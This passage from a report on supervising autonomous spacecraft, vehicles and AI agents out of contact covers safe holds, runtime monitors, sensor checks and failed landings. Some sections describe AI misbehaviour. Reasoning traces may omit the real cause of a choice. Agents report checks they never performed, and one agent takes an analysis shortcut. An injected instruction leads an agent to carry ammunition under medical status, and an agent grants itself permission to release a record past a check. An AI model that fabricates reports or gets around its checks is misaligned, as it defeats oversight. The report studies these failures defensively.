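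Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The stopped cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers treat each car as a separate case.

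During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then announced a software update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The update addresses the backlog by letting the software decide more without a person's confirmation, so safety at a dark junction depends more on the software being right.

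### What the trace may leave out

An operator with unlimited time could read every word of a reasoning trace and still not learn why the machine acted. A language model generates both its reasoning and its answer one token at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasoning includes what determined the answer. For example, a rover's model might favour a route because it resembles routes in its training data, while the trace gives the gentle slope as the reason. If the slope really is gentle, the operator would find nothing false in the trace.

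Passi and Singh, citing earlier research, warn that models' written explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. They argue that asking an agent why it acted is a poor substitute for a reliable record of what it did. In one case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group, and by chance its result was close enough to the right answer to pass. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined the steps the agent had taken.

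The fly case is a good argument for keeping a log of commands and results, so that operators can check what the agent computed regardless of the reasons it gave. An agent's own statements are weaker evidence. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first error was a fabrication, usually a fact, search result or check that the agent reported without having obtained or performed it. A language model classified the errors and no human checked a sample, so the exact share is uncertain. An operator who read only a message with a fabricated check would see the check reported as complete, although the agent had never performed it.

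Explanations can also make people less critical. Lumbroso reviews experiments in which an explanation made participants more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In one line of this research, people were better at judging answers when they could check a source or spot an inconsistency.

Lumbroso proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. If the rover chose a route because of its slope, a steeper slope should change the choice, and someone can test this by changing the slope. If the choice stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one, or at least not the only one. Operators could run this test on a copy of the model at the control centre, but the copy would need the same inputs as the machine, and a single 100-kilobyte image is larger than the 20,000-token trace.

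### Choosing the decisive steps

Arguably, operators need to read only the few steps on which the outcome depends. Passi and Singh recommend something similar, which they call "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency. One biologist they observed, whom they call Ryo, had an agent classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. As a quick check, Ryo looked at a plot of the left and right front legs' positions. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

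A plot like this takes seconds to read and uses far less data than a full trace. But Ryo could choose it only because he knew how flies walk and which mistakes to expect. The plot also misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python numbers list items from 0 and MATLAB numbers them from 1, so passing data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs would still alternate on the plot, so the error wouldn't show.

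When nobody knows in advance which step will matter, something has to search the record for it. Sun and colleagues tested eight language models on this task with their 100 coding sessions. Each model received the history up to but not including the user's objection, and had to identify the decision that the user should check and the evidence for it. The best models found at least one piece of the evidence that reviewers had marked in 55% of sessions. A method that first sorted the record into linked activities raised the best result to 61%.

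Without the sorting method, the average success rate across three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The sorting method added about 11 percentage points in the longest third. Selection therefore works worst on the records that an operator is least able to read in full.

People also have trouble finding where an error entered a run, even with the whole record and knowledge of how the run ended. For 88 of their failed runs, Wang and colleagues compared the step where they judged the error had entered with the step human reviewers had earlier marked as decisive. The two matched in 40 runs, but in 37 they placed the error earlier, typically by three steps. The reviewers had looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so they were not necessarily wrong. But an operator who saw only the marked step might find it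 sensible, since it often followed correctly from a false assumption already in the plan.

Software at the operator's end can search the trace only after the machine has sent all of it, which takes those 11 minutes at 1 kilobit per second. Selecting the parts to send on the machine avoids that wait, but the machine may never send the part that would reveal the problem, as with images and measurements.

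## Permission in advance, safe holds and limits on actions

When an operator cannot read or approve each step, they can still decide before contact ends which steps the machine may take. Eurasia Review calls this a mandate, in which people set the purpose, the limits and the conditions for acting alone, and the machine's records must show afterwards what it did. Machines that work out of contact today mostly run under some version of this arrangement. It restricts their actions but usually doesn't check whether their picture of the world is accurate.

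### Command sequences, fault protection and safe hold

The oldest kind of advance permission is the command sequence, a list of instructions that a spacecraft carries out at set times or when set conditions hold. Before sending one, engineers check it against the mission's operating rules, such as how close to the Sun a camera may point, and run it on a simulator.

A sequence can pass these tests and still fail. On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe flew past Pluto, its main computer tried to compress stored images while saving the commands for the flyby. The two jobs overloaded the computer, so the probe switched to its backup computer and stopped its scientific work. Messages took about four and a half hours each way, and the team needed three days to get the probe back to normal.

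Fault protection is onboard software that handles problems a sequence doesn't cover. It pairs monitors with responses. For example, one monitor might check for low battery voltage, and its response might switch off the heaters. A monitor usually waits until a symptom has lasted for several readings, so that one corrupted reading doesn't trigger the response. Many spacecraft also have a command-loss timer. If no command arrives for a set period, the software is programmed to respond as if the radio receiver has probably failed, and it switches to the spare.

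Voyager 2 had a timer that switched it to a spare receiver if it went too long without a command, whether the main receiver had failed or the controllers had sent nothing. In April 1978 the controllers were busy with other work and let the timer run out. As designed, the probe switched from its working receiver to the spare, which turned out to be defective. When it later switched back, the main receiver soon failed for good, and Voyager 2 has depended on the defective spare ever since.

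As a last resort, a spacecraft enters a safe hold, in which it typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off non-essential systems and waits for instructions from Earth. In *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues warn that this can stop a satellite's useful work for days or weeks. Their design therefore tries smaller remedies first. For example, if a reaction wheel, a spinning disc that turns the satellite, develops too much friction, the software could skip the imaging jobs that need fast turns.

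Ludwig and colleagues let the software take only actions that it can reverse or whose consequences are limited and well understood. It is not allowed to switch permanently to a backup wheel, but the design lists a switch to one among the options without irreversible side effects. Someone therefore has to confirm beforehand that switching back would work. The researchers had tested parts of the system in simulation but had only designed the part that would choose a remedy.

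### Runtime assurance

Fault protection mostly detects broken equipment. Runtime assurance is for a controller that works but may make bad decisions, often because engineers trained it on examples and cannot verify everything it might do. A monitor tracks how close the machine is to a safety boundary, and a switching rule determines when control passes from the complex controller to a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify.

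The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a drone must stay out of a zone. It flies towards the boundary at speed v, brakes at rate a, and checks its position every t seconds. The fallback must start braking at the first check that puts the estimated distance to the boundary at or below

v × t + v² / (2 × a) + e,

where e is the largest error that engineers expect in the position estimate. At 20 metres per second, with a check every half second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the drone covers 10 m between checks and needs another 50 m to stop. If engineers allow 15 m for error, it must start braking 75 m from the boundary. A larger allowance would make the drone safer, but would also keep it out of more airspace that it could have used.

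If jamming increases the real error to 40 m, the drone can end up 25 m inside the zone even though the monitor, the rule and the fallback all worked as verified. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, says that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, including its assumptions about faults and surroundings. An epistemic check could test one of those assumptions during the flight.

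Some of these parts have been used in flight. Advanced Space, which developed the software, reports that a neural network designed a manoeuvre on CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft sent to the Moon, and separate onboard software called Safety Check validated it. An earlier attempt triggered a software failure, which provided an unplanned test of the error handling.

In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). The flight also carried "guardrails", designed to intervene near safety boundaries, and "watchdogs", designed to switch to a backup when the network approaches a situation that engineers have not verified. Both ran in shadow mode, so they received live data and recorded how they would respond but could not act. The flight could therefore show when they would have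 intervened, but not whether a backup would have controlled the satellite safely.

### What operators have delegated in flight

NASA gave onboard software unusually broad authority as early as May 1999. Remote Agent, an experiment on the Deep Space 1 probe, received goals instead of a detailed sequence of commands. It made its own plan, carried it out and diagnosed faults. The ordinary fault protection stayed in place underneath, and controllers could switch the experiment off.

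On the second day, Remote Agent failed to shut down the probe's ion engine as planned because a rare coincidence of timing had left parts of the program waiting for each other. Ground tests had missed the error. The experiment still succeeded, partly because controllers were able to stop the run. A shorter run three days later achieved the remaining goals, including recovery from simulated faults.

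Later missions routinely delegated narrower decisions. With AEGIS, software for Mars rovers, scientists describe the kind of rock they want, and the rover finds a match in its images and aims an instrument at it. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., 2017) reported that Curiosity picked the preferred material 93% of the time on new ground, compared with about 24% expected without the software. Perseverance began choosing targets this way in 2022. The task is a good one to delegate because a wrong choice usually wastes only a measurement.

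A bad route can end a mission, as when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Human planners normally choose Perseverance's waypoints, the fixed locations where it starts following new instructions, and usually place them no more than 100 m apart. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, chose the waypoints instead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover covered 210 m on the first drive and 246 m on the second.

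Claude did all its work on Earth. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude studied orbital images and slope data, built a path from ten-metre segments, and then criticised and revised the path. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. During the drives, the rover's own navigation software steered around obstacles between waypoints.

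The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. A digital twin can use the terrain data engineers supply to predict how the rover will respond to commands, but it cannot show a hazard missing from that data. People found the problem here because they had another source of evidence and the parked rover could wait while they examined it. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve planning time, which makes it tempting to spend less time on review.

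Operators can also expand a machine's permissions in stages. NASA's *ASTRA TechPort* describes plans for software that would begin by monitoring a commercial satellite's health and following its flight, with people on the ground validating the results. The software would start sending commands only after the satellite had met all its other objectives and its owner had agreed, when a mistake would do far less harm than at the start.

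### A language model supervising a controller in orbit

Most spacecraft computers are too slow for large language models, and even a small model can take minutes to answer. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) tested whether a model this slow could still supervise a faster controller. The task was to keep a computer as busy as possible without letting it overheat. A controller trained by trial and error continuously adjusted 15 processor cores. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers) ran on a sixteenth core. It reviewed summaries of the results and changed one setting, which determined how much the controller experimented instead of repeating what had worked.

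The model could choose only among a few preset options, such as raising the setting within a fixed range or leaving it unchanged. It never controlled the cores directly. Mousist ran the system in a laboratory and then on the outside of the International Space Station, and counted how often a temperature sensor exceeded its limit.

| Test | Data collected before each review | Violations, controller alone | Violations with the language model | Change |
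|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 24 hours | 60 min | 88.7 | 51.3 | −42% |
| Space Station | 15 min | 66 | 82 | +24% |
| Space Station | 90 min | 66 | 22.3 | −66% |

In the laboratory the temperature around the computer changed slowly, but the Space Station spends about 45 minutes of each 90-minute orbit in sunlight and 45 in shadow. The model took between 40 seconds and more than 8 minutes to reply, so with the 15-minute setting some advice was out of date before it took effect. Although the supervisor ran on the same chip, it had the same problem as an operator on Earth whose command reaches a rover after the view has changed. The 90-minute setting covered a whole orbit, and because one orbit is much like the next, the advice was still useful when it arrived.

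Average processor use rose from 40% to 48% with the 90-minute setting, so the improvement did not come from simply slowing the computer down. With the 15-minute setting, processor use had fallen to 23%.

The evidence for harm at 15 minutes is weak, because the increase of 16 violations is smaller than the typical variation between runs. The fall of about 44 at 90 minutes is more convincing, but its cause is less certain, because the longer setting also meant fewer changes to the controller, which might have helped even without matching the orbit. A test at, say, 70 minutes could help separate the two explanations. Mousist concludes that language models are unsuitable for intervening in real time unless they respond much faster than the process they supervise.

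### Limits on a series of actions

Language-model agents that work through software tools need another kind of limit, because actions that are each permitted can together break a rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from military medical evacuation. An agent requests protected medical status for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then adds ammunition to the free-text part of the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The rules allow a marked medical aircraft to cross, but not with ammunition on board.

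To catch such cases, Kekatos and colleagues combined checks on location, the order and timing of actions, and the meaning of text. Their software tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and lets the agent carry it out only if the result breaks no rule. Checking took about five microseconds per event, so the software could review every action without the delay that a human reviewer adds.

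A simpler check that evaluated one action at a time let through two-thirds of nine attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate runs. The combined checks, on their strictest setting, stopped all nine attacks and blocked no legitimate runs. The researchers also simulated 400 missions in which a planner had to deliver a casualty's medical record without knowing the rules about who could receive it. Violations fell from 77% of missions to none, while successful deliveries fell from 100% to 85%, because some missions had no reachable destination that the rules permitted.

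In another test, a small language model replaced the planner. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction, the model broke the rules in 6 of 12 missions without the checks and in none of 12 with them. But the checks also blocked an average of 4.6 actions per mission when no instruction was planted. The model could try something else, but on a remote machine each blocked action would use time and power.

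Kekatos and colleagues also looked for ways around their own checks and found two serious gaps. First, three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. Second, the agent could grant itself permission to release a record and then release it. The timing check accepted this because it tested only whether permission had been given earlier, not who had given it. The researchers fixed this second gap by recording who gave each permission, a basic form of provenance.

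These results come from simulations with attacks that the researchers designed. The text check looks for a fixed list of words, so an agent that called the ammunition something else could get past it. A correct rule can still fail if the information it relies on is wrong or incomplete.

### Rules for lost contact

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, has addressed lost contact since its first version in 2012. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version required designers to ensure that such weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed or degraded.

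The January 2023 revision requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator, and during an outage it can only end the attack. For weapons designed to select targets without an operator, losing contact does not by itself remove permission to attack. The main control over most of these weapons is a review by senior officials before development and again before use.

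The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships, followed by a mandatory one taking effect in 2032. Drafts of the code require designers to define an operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, and fallback states for when it can't stay within them. Slowing down and drifting may be a safe fallback for a ship that loses contact far from land, but in a busy channel the ship could drift into another vessel.

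Other laws place duties on the people who supervise machines. The rules for lost contact instead govern how engineers build the machine.

### When a safe hold fails

A safe hold works only if waiting is safe. A spacecraft entering the Martian atmosphere can't stop and wait for instructions, because it reaches the ground in about seven minutes and a message to Earth can take longer than that. For short critical events, engineers often change the fault protection so that the spacecraft repairs what it can and continues. New Horizons flew its closest approach to Pluto this way, because a three-day stop like the one on 4 July would have made it miss the flyby. But this approach depends on having a suitable remedy ready, and pre-written procedures tend to fail on unforeseen faults.

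A system that waits for instructions must also be able to receive them. Otter 24C, a satellite built to inspect dead spacecraft, launched on 1 October 2026 and was beyond recovery by early November. Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, reports that the satellite's operator, Starfish Space, found that an error in the fault protection had turned off the radio and prevented contact from resuming. This software was meant to keep the satellite recoverable, but without the radio the operators had no way to intervene.

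A fallback can also work as planned in a situation that the machine has misclassified. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started the planned response, which was to pull out of traffic. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 m, reaching roughly 12 km/h, before it stopped again.

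Pulling over at low speed is normally safe, so a check on speed and position would have allowed it. But the car lacked adequate evidence that nobody was underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view and that the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The movement took only seconds, too little time for a remote supervisor to understand the scene and intervene.

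Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after such collisions. That is a better default when someone may be under the car, but it could be a terrible one on a railway crossing. Whichever fallback designers choose, the machine needs evidence that it fits the situation.

### A mission without commands from Earth

AstroForge, a company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to launch Autonomy-1 in 2027, a spacecraft meant to complete its entire mission after leaving the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The company intends to test the software in shadow mode first. People will still choose the goals and limits before launch, but they will not correct the spacecraft during the mission.

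The company's experience with Odin, an earlier probe that it lost, helps explain the appeal. AstroForge's *Odin't* describes how ground station problems wasted "the most valuable contact window". The first signal came seven hours into the mission, from an amateur radio operator in Germany with a 22-metre dish. A probe that could carry on alone would be less exposed to such problems. But it would have no operator to rescue it from an error in its own software, whereas Deep Space 1 had one when Remote Agent stopped responding correctly.

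Robert Ambrose, who once led NASA's software, robotics and simulation division, has described both sides of this choice, though he was discussing space autonomy in general rather than AstroForge. *等地球回覆，可能已錯過機會* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on an IEEE Spectrum interview, recounts his example of a probe that comes across a sudden plume of water vapour from Jupiter's moon Europa. By the time Earth learned of the plume and replied, the chance to fly through it could be gone. But Ambrose also warned that every additional path a machine's decisions can take makes the machine harder to verify. If a machine meets ten situations in turn and has three possible responses to each, engineers face 59,049 possible paths.

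Eurasia Review argues for keeping an autonomous spacecraft within a precise mandate and, when contact returns, checking which permissions are still valid. Autonomy-1 could have such a mandate if its makers set tight limits before launch. It could also send data back, since the company has ruled out only commands sent to the spacecraft. But if the data showed that a permission had become dangerous, the operators could not withdraw it without giving up the aim of the mission.

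## Checking sensor readings against each other and against a model

A limit on a machine's height or position works only if the machine estimates that height or position correctly. The oldest epistemic checks test the estimate by comparing sensor readings with one another or with a model's predictions. NASA (1966) studied such a check for the lunar lander, which had a primary guidance system and a backup. If the two disagreed, the crew would know that one had failed but not which one, so the study examined whether the landing radar could identify the faulty system.

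### The innovation test

Most navigation software uses a Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the machine's state and of how uncertain that estimate is. The filter predicts each sensor reading before it arrives. Engineers call the difference between the reading and the prediction the innovation, and the filter uses it to correct the estimate.

Carpenter and D’Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give the standard test for deciding whether to use a reading. For a single sensor, the score is

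(reading − prediction)² / (p² + m²),

where p is the standard deviation of the error in the prediction and m is that of the error in the sensor. If both errors are random and as large as the engineers assumed, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical curve that gives the chance of exceeding any value. A healthy sensor scores above 6.63 only 1% of the time.

Suppose a lander's software predicts an altitude of 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 16 m, and the altimeter's standard deviation is 12 m. The combined standard deviation is 20 m. If the altimeter reads 1,100 m, the score is (100 / 20)² = 25, and the software rejects the reading because the score is above the threshold of 6.63. Random error alone would produce a score this high less than once in a million readings.

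But the score shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree. If the lander has just crossed the edge of a crater and the ground is 100 m lower, the test rejects a correct reading. The next readings will also differ from the prediction by about 100 m, so the software will keep rejecting them until the combined standard deviation has grown from 20 m to about 39 m, which brings the score below the threshold.

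A filter's calculated uncertainty normally grows when no readings come in, but if it starts out much too small, the filter can reject good readings for a long time. Carpenter and D'Souza therefore recommend underweighting, which gives new measurements less influence so that the calculated uncertainty doesn't shrink faster than the real error. They also recommend a backup estimate that new readings never alter, and a setting for each type of measurement that lets an operator apply the test, block the readings or make the filter accept them. On a Mars mission, an operator could change that setting between drives but not during a landing.

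Rejecting readings also distorts the data that engineers use to judge the filter. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) examines how the scores of accepted readings stop following the chi-squared distribution because the test has removed the largest ones. For one healthy sensor and a threshold of 6.63, the average score falls only slightly, from 1 to about 0.93. But if the real errors are twice as large as assumed, the average is 4 over all readings and only about 1.8 over accepted ones. The share of rejected readings is a better warning here, because it rises from 1% to about 20%.

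### Missed faults and false rejections

A low threshold catches faults sooner but rejects more good readings. USAFA's *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, a US Air Force course text, gives the example of a satellite signal whose error grows by 3 metres per second, with a combined standard deviation of 5 metres. The table extends the example to four thresholds. It assumes one test a second and ignores random noise in the detection times.

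| Threshold | False alarms with a healthy sensor | Time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | One every 22 s | 3.3 s |
| 6.63 | One every 100 s | 4.3 s |
| 8.83 | One every 5.6 min | 5.0 s |
| 23.9 | One every 12 days | 8.1 s |

The highest threshold seems worthwhile here because it almost eliminates false alarms and adds less than five seconds to detection. It adds much more time when faults develop slowly. If the error grew by 3 centimetres per second, detection would take about 6 minutes at the lowest threshold and 14 minutes at the highest.

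Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that the prediction stays correct. The filter uses every accepted reading to correct its estimate, so a slow drift shifts the prediction in the same direction, and the score may never become large.

Adding up scores over time helps catch small, persistent errors. Over 30 readings, a healthy sensor's scores add up to 30 on average and exceed 50.9 only 1% of the time. If every reading has the same error of one standard deviation, the sum averages 60, though a test of one reading would usually miss the error. At one reading per second, collecting the sum takes 30 seconds, which a lander may not have.

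The right threshold for rejecting a reading also depends on what other data the machine has. An aircraft that receives signals from ten satellites can usually discard one and lose little, but a lander that rejects its only altimeter has to rely on its own prediction, which may be the source of the error.

### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation manages this trade-off with a certified procedure called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite-navigation receiver has to work out four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. With four satellites, it can normally find a position that fits all four signals exactly, even if one is wrong.

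With a fifth satellite, the receiver can detect a fault, because a wrong signal usually leaves the five without a common solution. It still can't identify the wrong signal, because any four of the five will fit a solution. With six satellites, it can drop each in turn and test the remaining five. Usually only the set without the faulty satellite agrees, so the receiver excludes that satellite and uses the other five.

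Some faults are too small for the test to detect but still matter, especially when the satellites are badly placed. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, a distance that the position error should almost never exceed even if the test has missed a fault in one satellite. It compares this with the alert limit, the largest error allowed in the current phase of flight. For many instrument approaches without vertical guidance, the limit is 0.3 nautical miles, or 556 m. If the protection level is 400 m, the crew can use the position. If it is 700 m, the receiver must warn them not to rely on it, even though the actual error might be only 5 m.

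The dangerous case, which USAFA calls hazardous misleading information, is when the true error exceeds the protection level and the fault goes undetected. A single filter's uncertainty estimate doesn't reveal the fault, because the filter calculates it from the errors that engineers assumed, and a fault doesn't change those assumptions. The course describes a design that runs several filters in parallel, each ignoring a different satellite. If one satellite is faulty, the filter that ignores it still has a sound estimate.

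Jamming mostly makes these checks unavailable. A drone that receives eight satellites and loses three can still detect that a signal is faulty, but can no longer tell which one to exclude. If it loses one more, it can calculate a position but not test it. The software can, however, count the missing satellites and switch to a fallback.

Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, is harder to handle because the number of satellites stays high. One false signal disagrees with the others, and in a demonstration that USAFA describes, the parallel filters isolated it within a few seconds. With two false signals, the software has to test filters that leave out pairs of satellites, and the protection level grows. But if an attacker imitates every satellite and makes the signals agree on a false position, every comparison passes.

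An inertial unit tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation. Because it needs no outside signal, it can expose a sudden jump to a false satellite position. But its own estimate drifts, so the navigation filter regularly corrects it with satellite data. An attacker who shifts the false position by half a metre each second moves it 300 m in ten minutes, and the filter may treat each small shift as ordinary inertial drift.

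### Three lost landers

Investigators of three failed landings found that the vehicles had onboard checks, but they did not blame a broken sensor for any of the losses. The accidents fit what Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call system failures in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, where parts that each work as specified interact in an unexpected way.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) could identify only a probable cause, though with little doubt. Each of the three legs had a touchdown sensor. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of the first contact, or the lander might tip over. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 m above the ground, the jolt could make a sensor falsely signal touchdown for 5 to 33 milliseconds.

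The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and counted a touchdown only after two positive readings in a row. Any false signal that lasted 20 milliseconds or more passed this check, and the software stored the result. At 40 m it ran another check, which would have marked a sensor as failed if it was indicating touchdown. By then the sensors correctly showed no contact, so they passed. But the stored result from 1,500 m still indicated a touchdown, and the software used it to shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

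Mars Polar Lander's software checked the touchdown sensor at 40 m, but it tested the sensor's current reading instead of the stored result it was about to use. It also did not compare the touchdown signal with the radar, which had just measured 40 m. Engineers corrected the next lander's software with a single line that cleared the stored result. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns.

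Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a shortened version of the inquiry report, explains that when the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure. The unit raised a flag to show that it had reached its maximum rate. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. Meanwhile, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The calculated orientation was about 165 degrees wrong, so the lander appeared almost upside down.

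The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted that distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the estimated angle from vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would give an altitude of −3.9 km.

On the Schiaparelli lander, a consistency check between the radar and the inertial unit correctly failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had expected only the radar to cause a mismatch. Landing without the radar was impossible, so they had programmed the software to use it anyway after a time limit. The software then calculated a negative altitude, released the parachute early, and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

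In this case the check gave the right result, but the programmed response was wrong. The software also lacked simpler checks, such as that an altitude above the ground cannot be negative and that an upside-down lander would not receive radar echoes from the ground. The inquiry board thought a landing might still have been possible if the software had used the radar to work out the lander's orientation.

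Hakuto-R Mission 1 had the opposite problem. According to ispace (2023), the Japanese company that operated this Moon lander, its measured altitude rose sharply when it crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, shortly before its planned landing on 26 April 2023. The software classed the altitude sensor, which SpaceNews identifies as a laser rangefinder, as faulty and rejected its readings from then on. The lander slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned, when its estimated altitude was zero, but its real altitude was about 5 km. It continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

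The software included the check, but the check rejected a true reading. Adjusting the threshold would hardly have helped, because with the 20 m standard deviation from the earlier example, a 3 km difference gives a score of 22,500. The software could have predicted the jump using a map of the terrain along the route. It could also have re-evaluated the sensor when its readings stayed consistent with one another after the cliff. ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review in 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

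On both Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R, the software detected a real disagreement and then applied a response that designers had chosen beforehand. Schiaparelli's software kept the radar readings, which were correct, without checking the orientation. Hakuto-R's software rejected correct rangefinder readings because they disagreed with its prediction.

The Schiaparelli inquiry board recommended several new checks, including one to catch an altitude that changes from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. But a general limit on sudden altitude changes would be risky, because it would also reject a true reading over a cliff like the one Hakuto-R crossed. Unless a reading is impossible, software needs more evidence before rejecting it.

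A more forgiving check would not have saved ispace's next lander. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that investigators found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor. ispace said valid altitude readings came too late for the lander to slow down enough.

### Working out which part is wrong

Model-based diagnosis software searches for the most likely explanation of all the readings together, so designers don't have to choose in advance which sensor to treat as faulty. Livingstone, the diagnosis program in Remote Agent, used a model that listed the ways each component could work or fail, how likely each failure was, and what the sensors should show in each case. When the readings contradicted the expected state, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of working and failed components that fit the readings.

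Suppose the software switches a camera off, but a status sensor still reports "on" while a separate meter shows no current. A broken status sensor would explain both readings. If the switch were stuck on instead, the current meter must have failed too. If each part fails independently once in a thousand flights, the single fault is about a thousand times more likely than the double one. During the 1999 flight, controllers simulated a false sensor reading, and Remote Agent correctly disregarded it.

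Schiaparelli's software might have found the right explanation if it had used a model that allowed for a wrong orientation estimate as well as a faulty radar. But this method works only if engineers have modelled the part that fails. Livingstone could not diagnose the timing error in Remote Agent's software because its model described only the spacecraft's hardware.

In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) use a newer model-based program, MONSID, on a test lander at JPL. They are preparing for missions such as a battery-powered lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. The lander could communicate directly with Earth for only about 40 hours during each of Europa's 85-hour orbits, so waiting in a safe hold could waste much of its mission. If MONSID traces a problem to a damaged joint in the robot arm, the software can recalibrate the arm and continue.

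Sometimes the readings fit two explanations equally well. Touma and colleagues cite a spacecraft planner that handles this by choosing movements, called epistemic actions, whose results would depend on which part had failed. It also limits the risk of a collision during these movements. In simulations and tests on a free-floating spacecraft simulator, the planner isolated faults faster than methods that waited for the evidence to appear.

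### Faults that sensors share

Comparing sensors works best when they fail for different reasons. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 flights and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a cause that affects both, such as an error in shared software, both fail about once in 10,000 flights, or 100 times as often. The sensors may then give the same wrong value, and comparing them would not detect the error.

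The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two identical inertial units running the same software. A number grew too large for the space the software had reserved for it, and both units shut down a fraction of a second apart. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. A backup unit protects well against a worn-out part, but this one ran the same calculation as the main unit and failed the same way.

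Majority voting has the same weakness. After the loss of Mars Polar Lander, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. False signals lasted long enough to have stopped the engines on one leg in the first test and on two legs in the second. A rule that required two of the three legs to agree would therefore have prevented the shutdown in the first test but not in the second.

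Ground tests can share a fault with the system they are supposed to check. Schiaparelli's engineers simulated many landings under varied conditions, but every run used the same parachute model, so varying the conditions couldn't expose an error in that model. The model left out rapid changes in the parachute's open area, which, according to Tolker-Nielsen, could alone explain the lander's violent swinging. When NASA's engineers ran a more detailed model after the crash, the swinging exceeded the inertial unit's limit in a significant number of runs.

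Sensors that work on different physical principles give better protection because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other in the same way. If Hakuto-R had carried a radar altimeter that agreed with the laser after the lander passed over the cliff, that would have been good evidence that the software's prediction was wrong. The software would still have needed a rule allowing two agreeing sensors to override its prediction.

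### Testing a whole picture of the world

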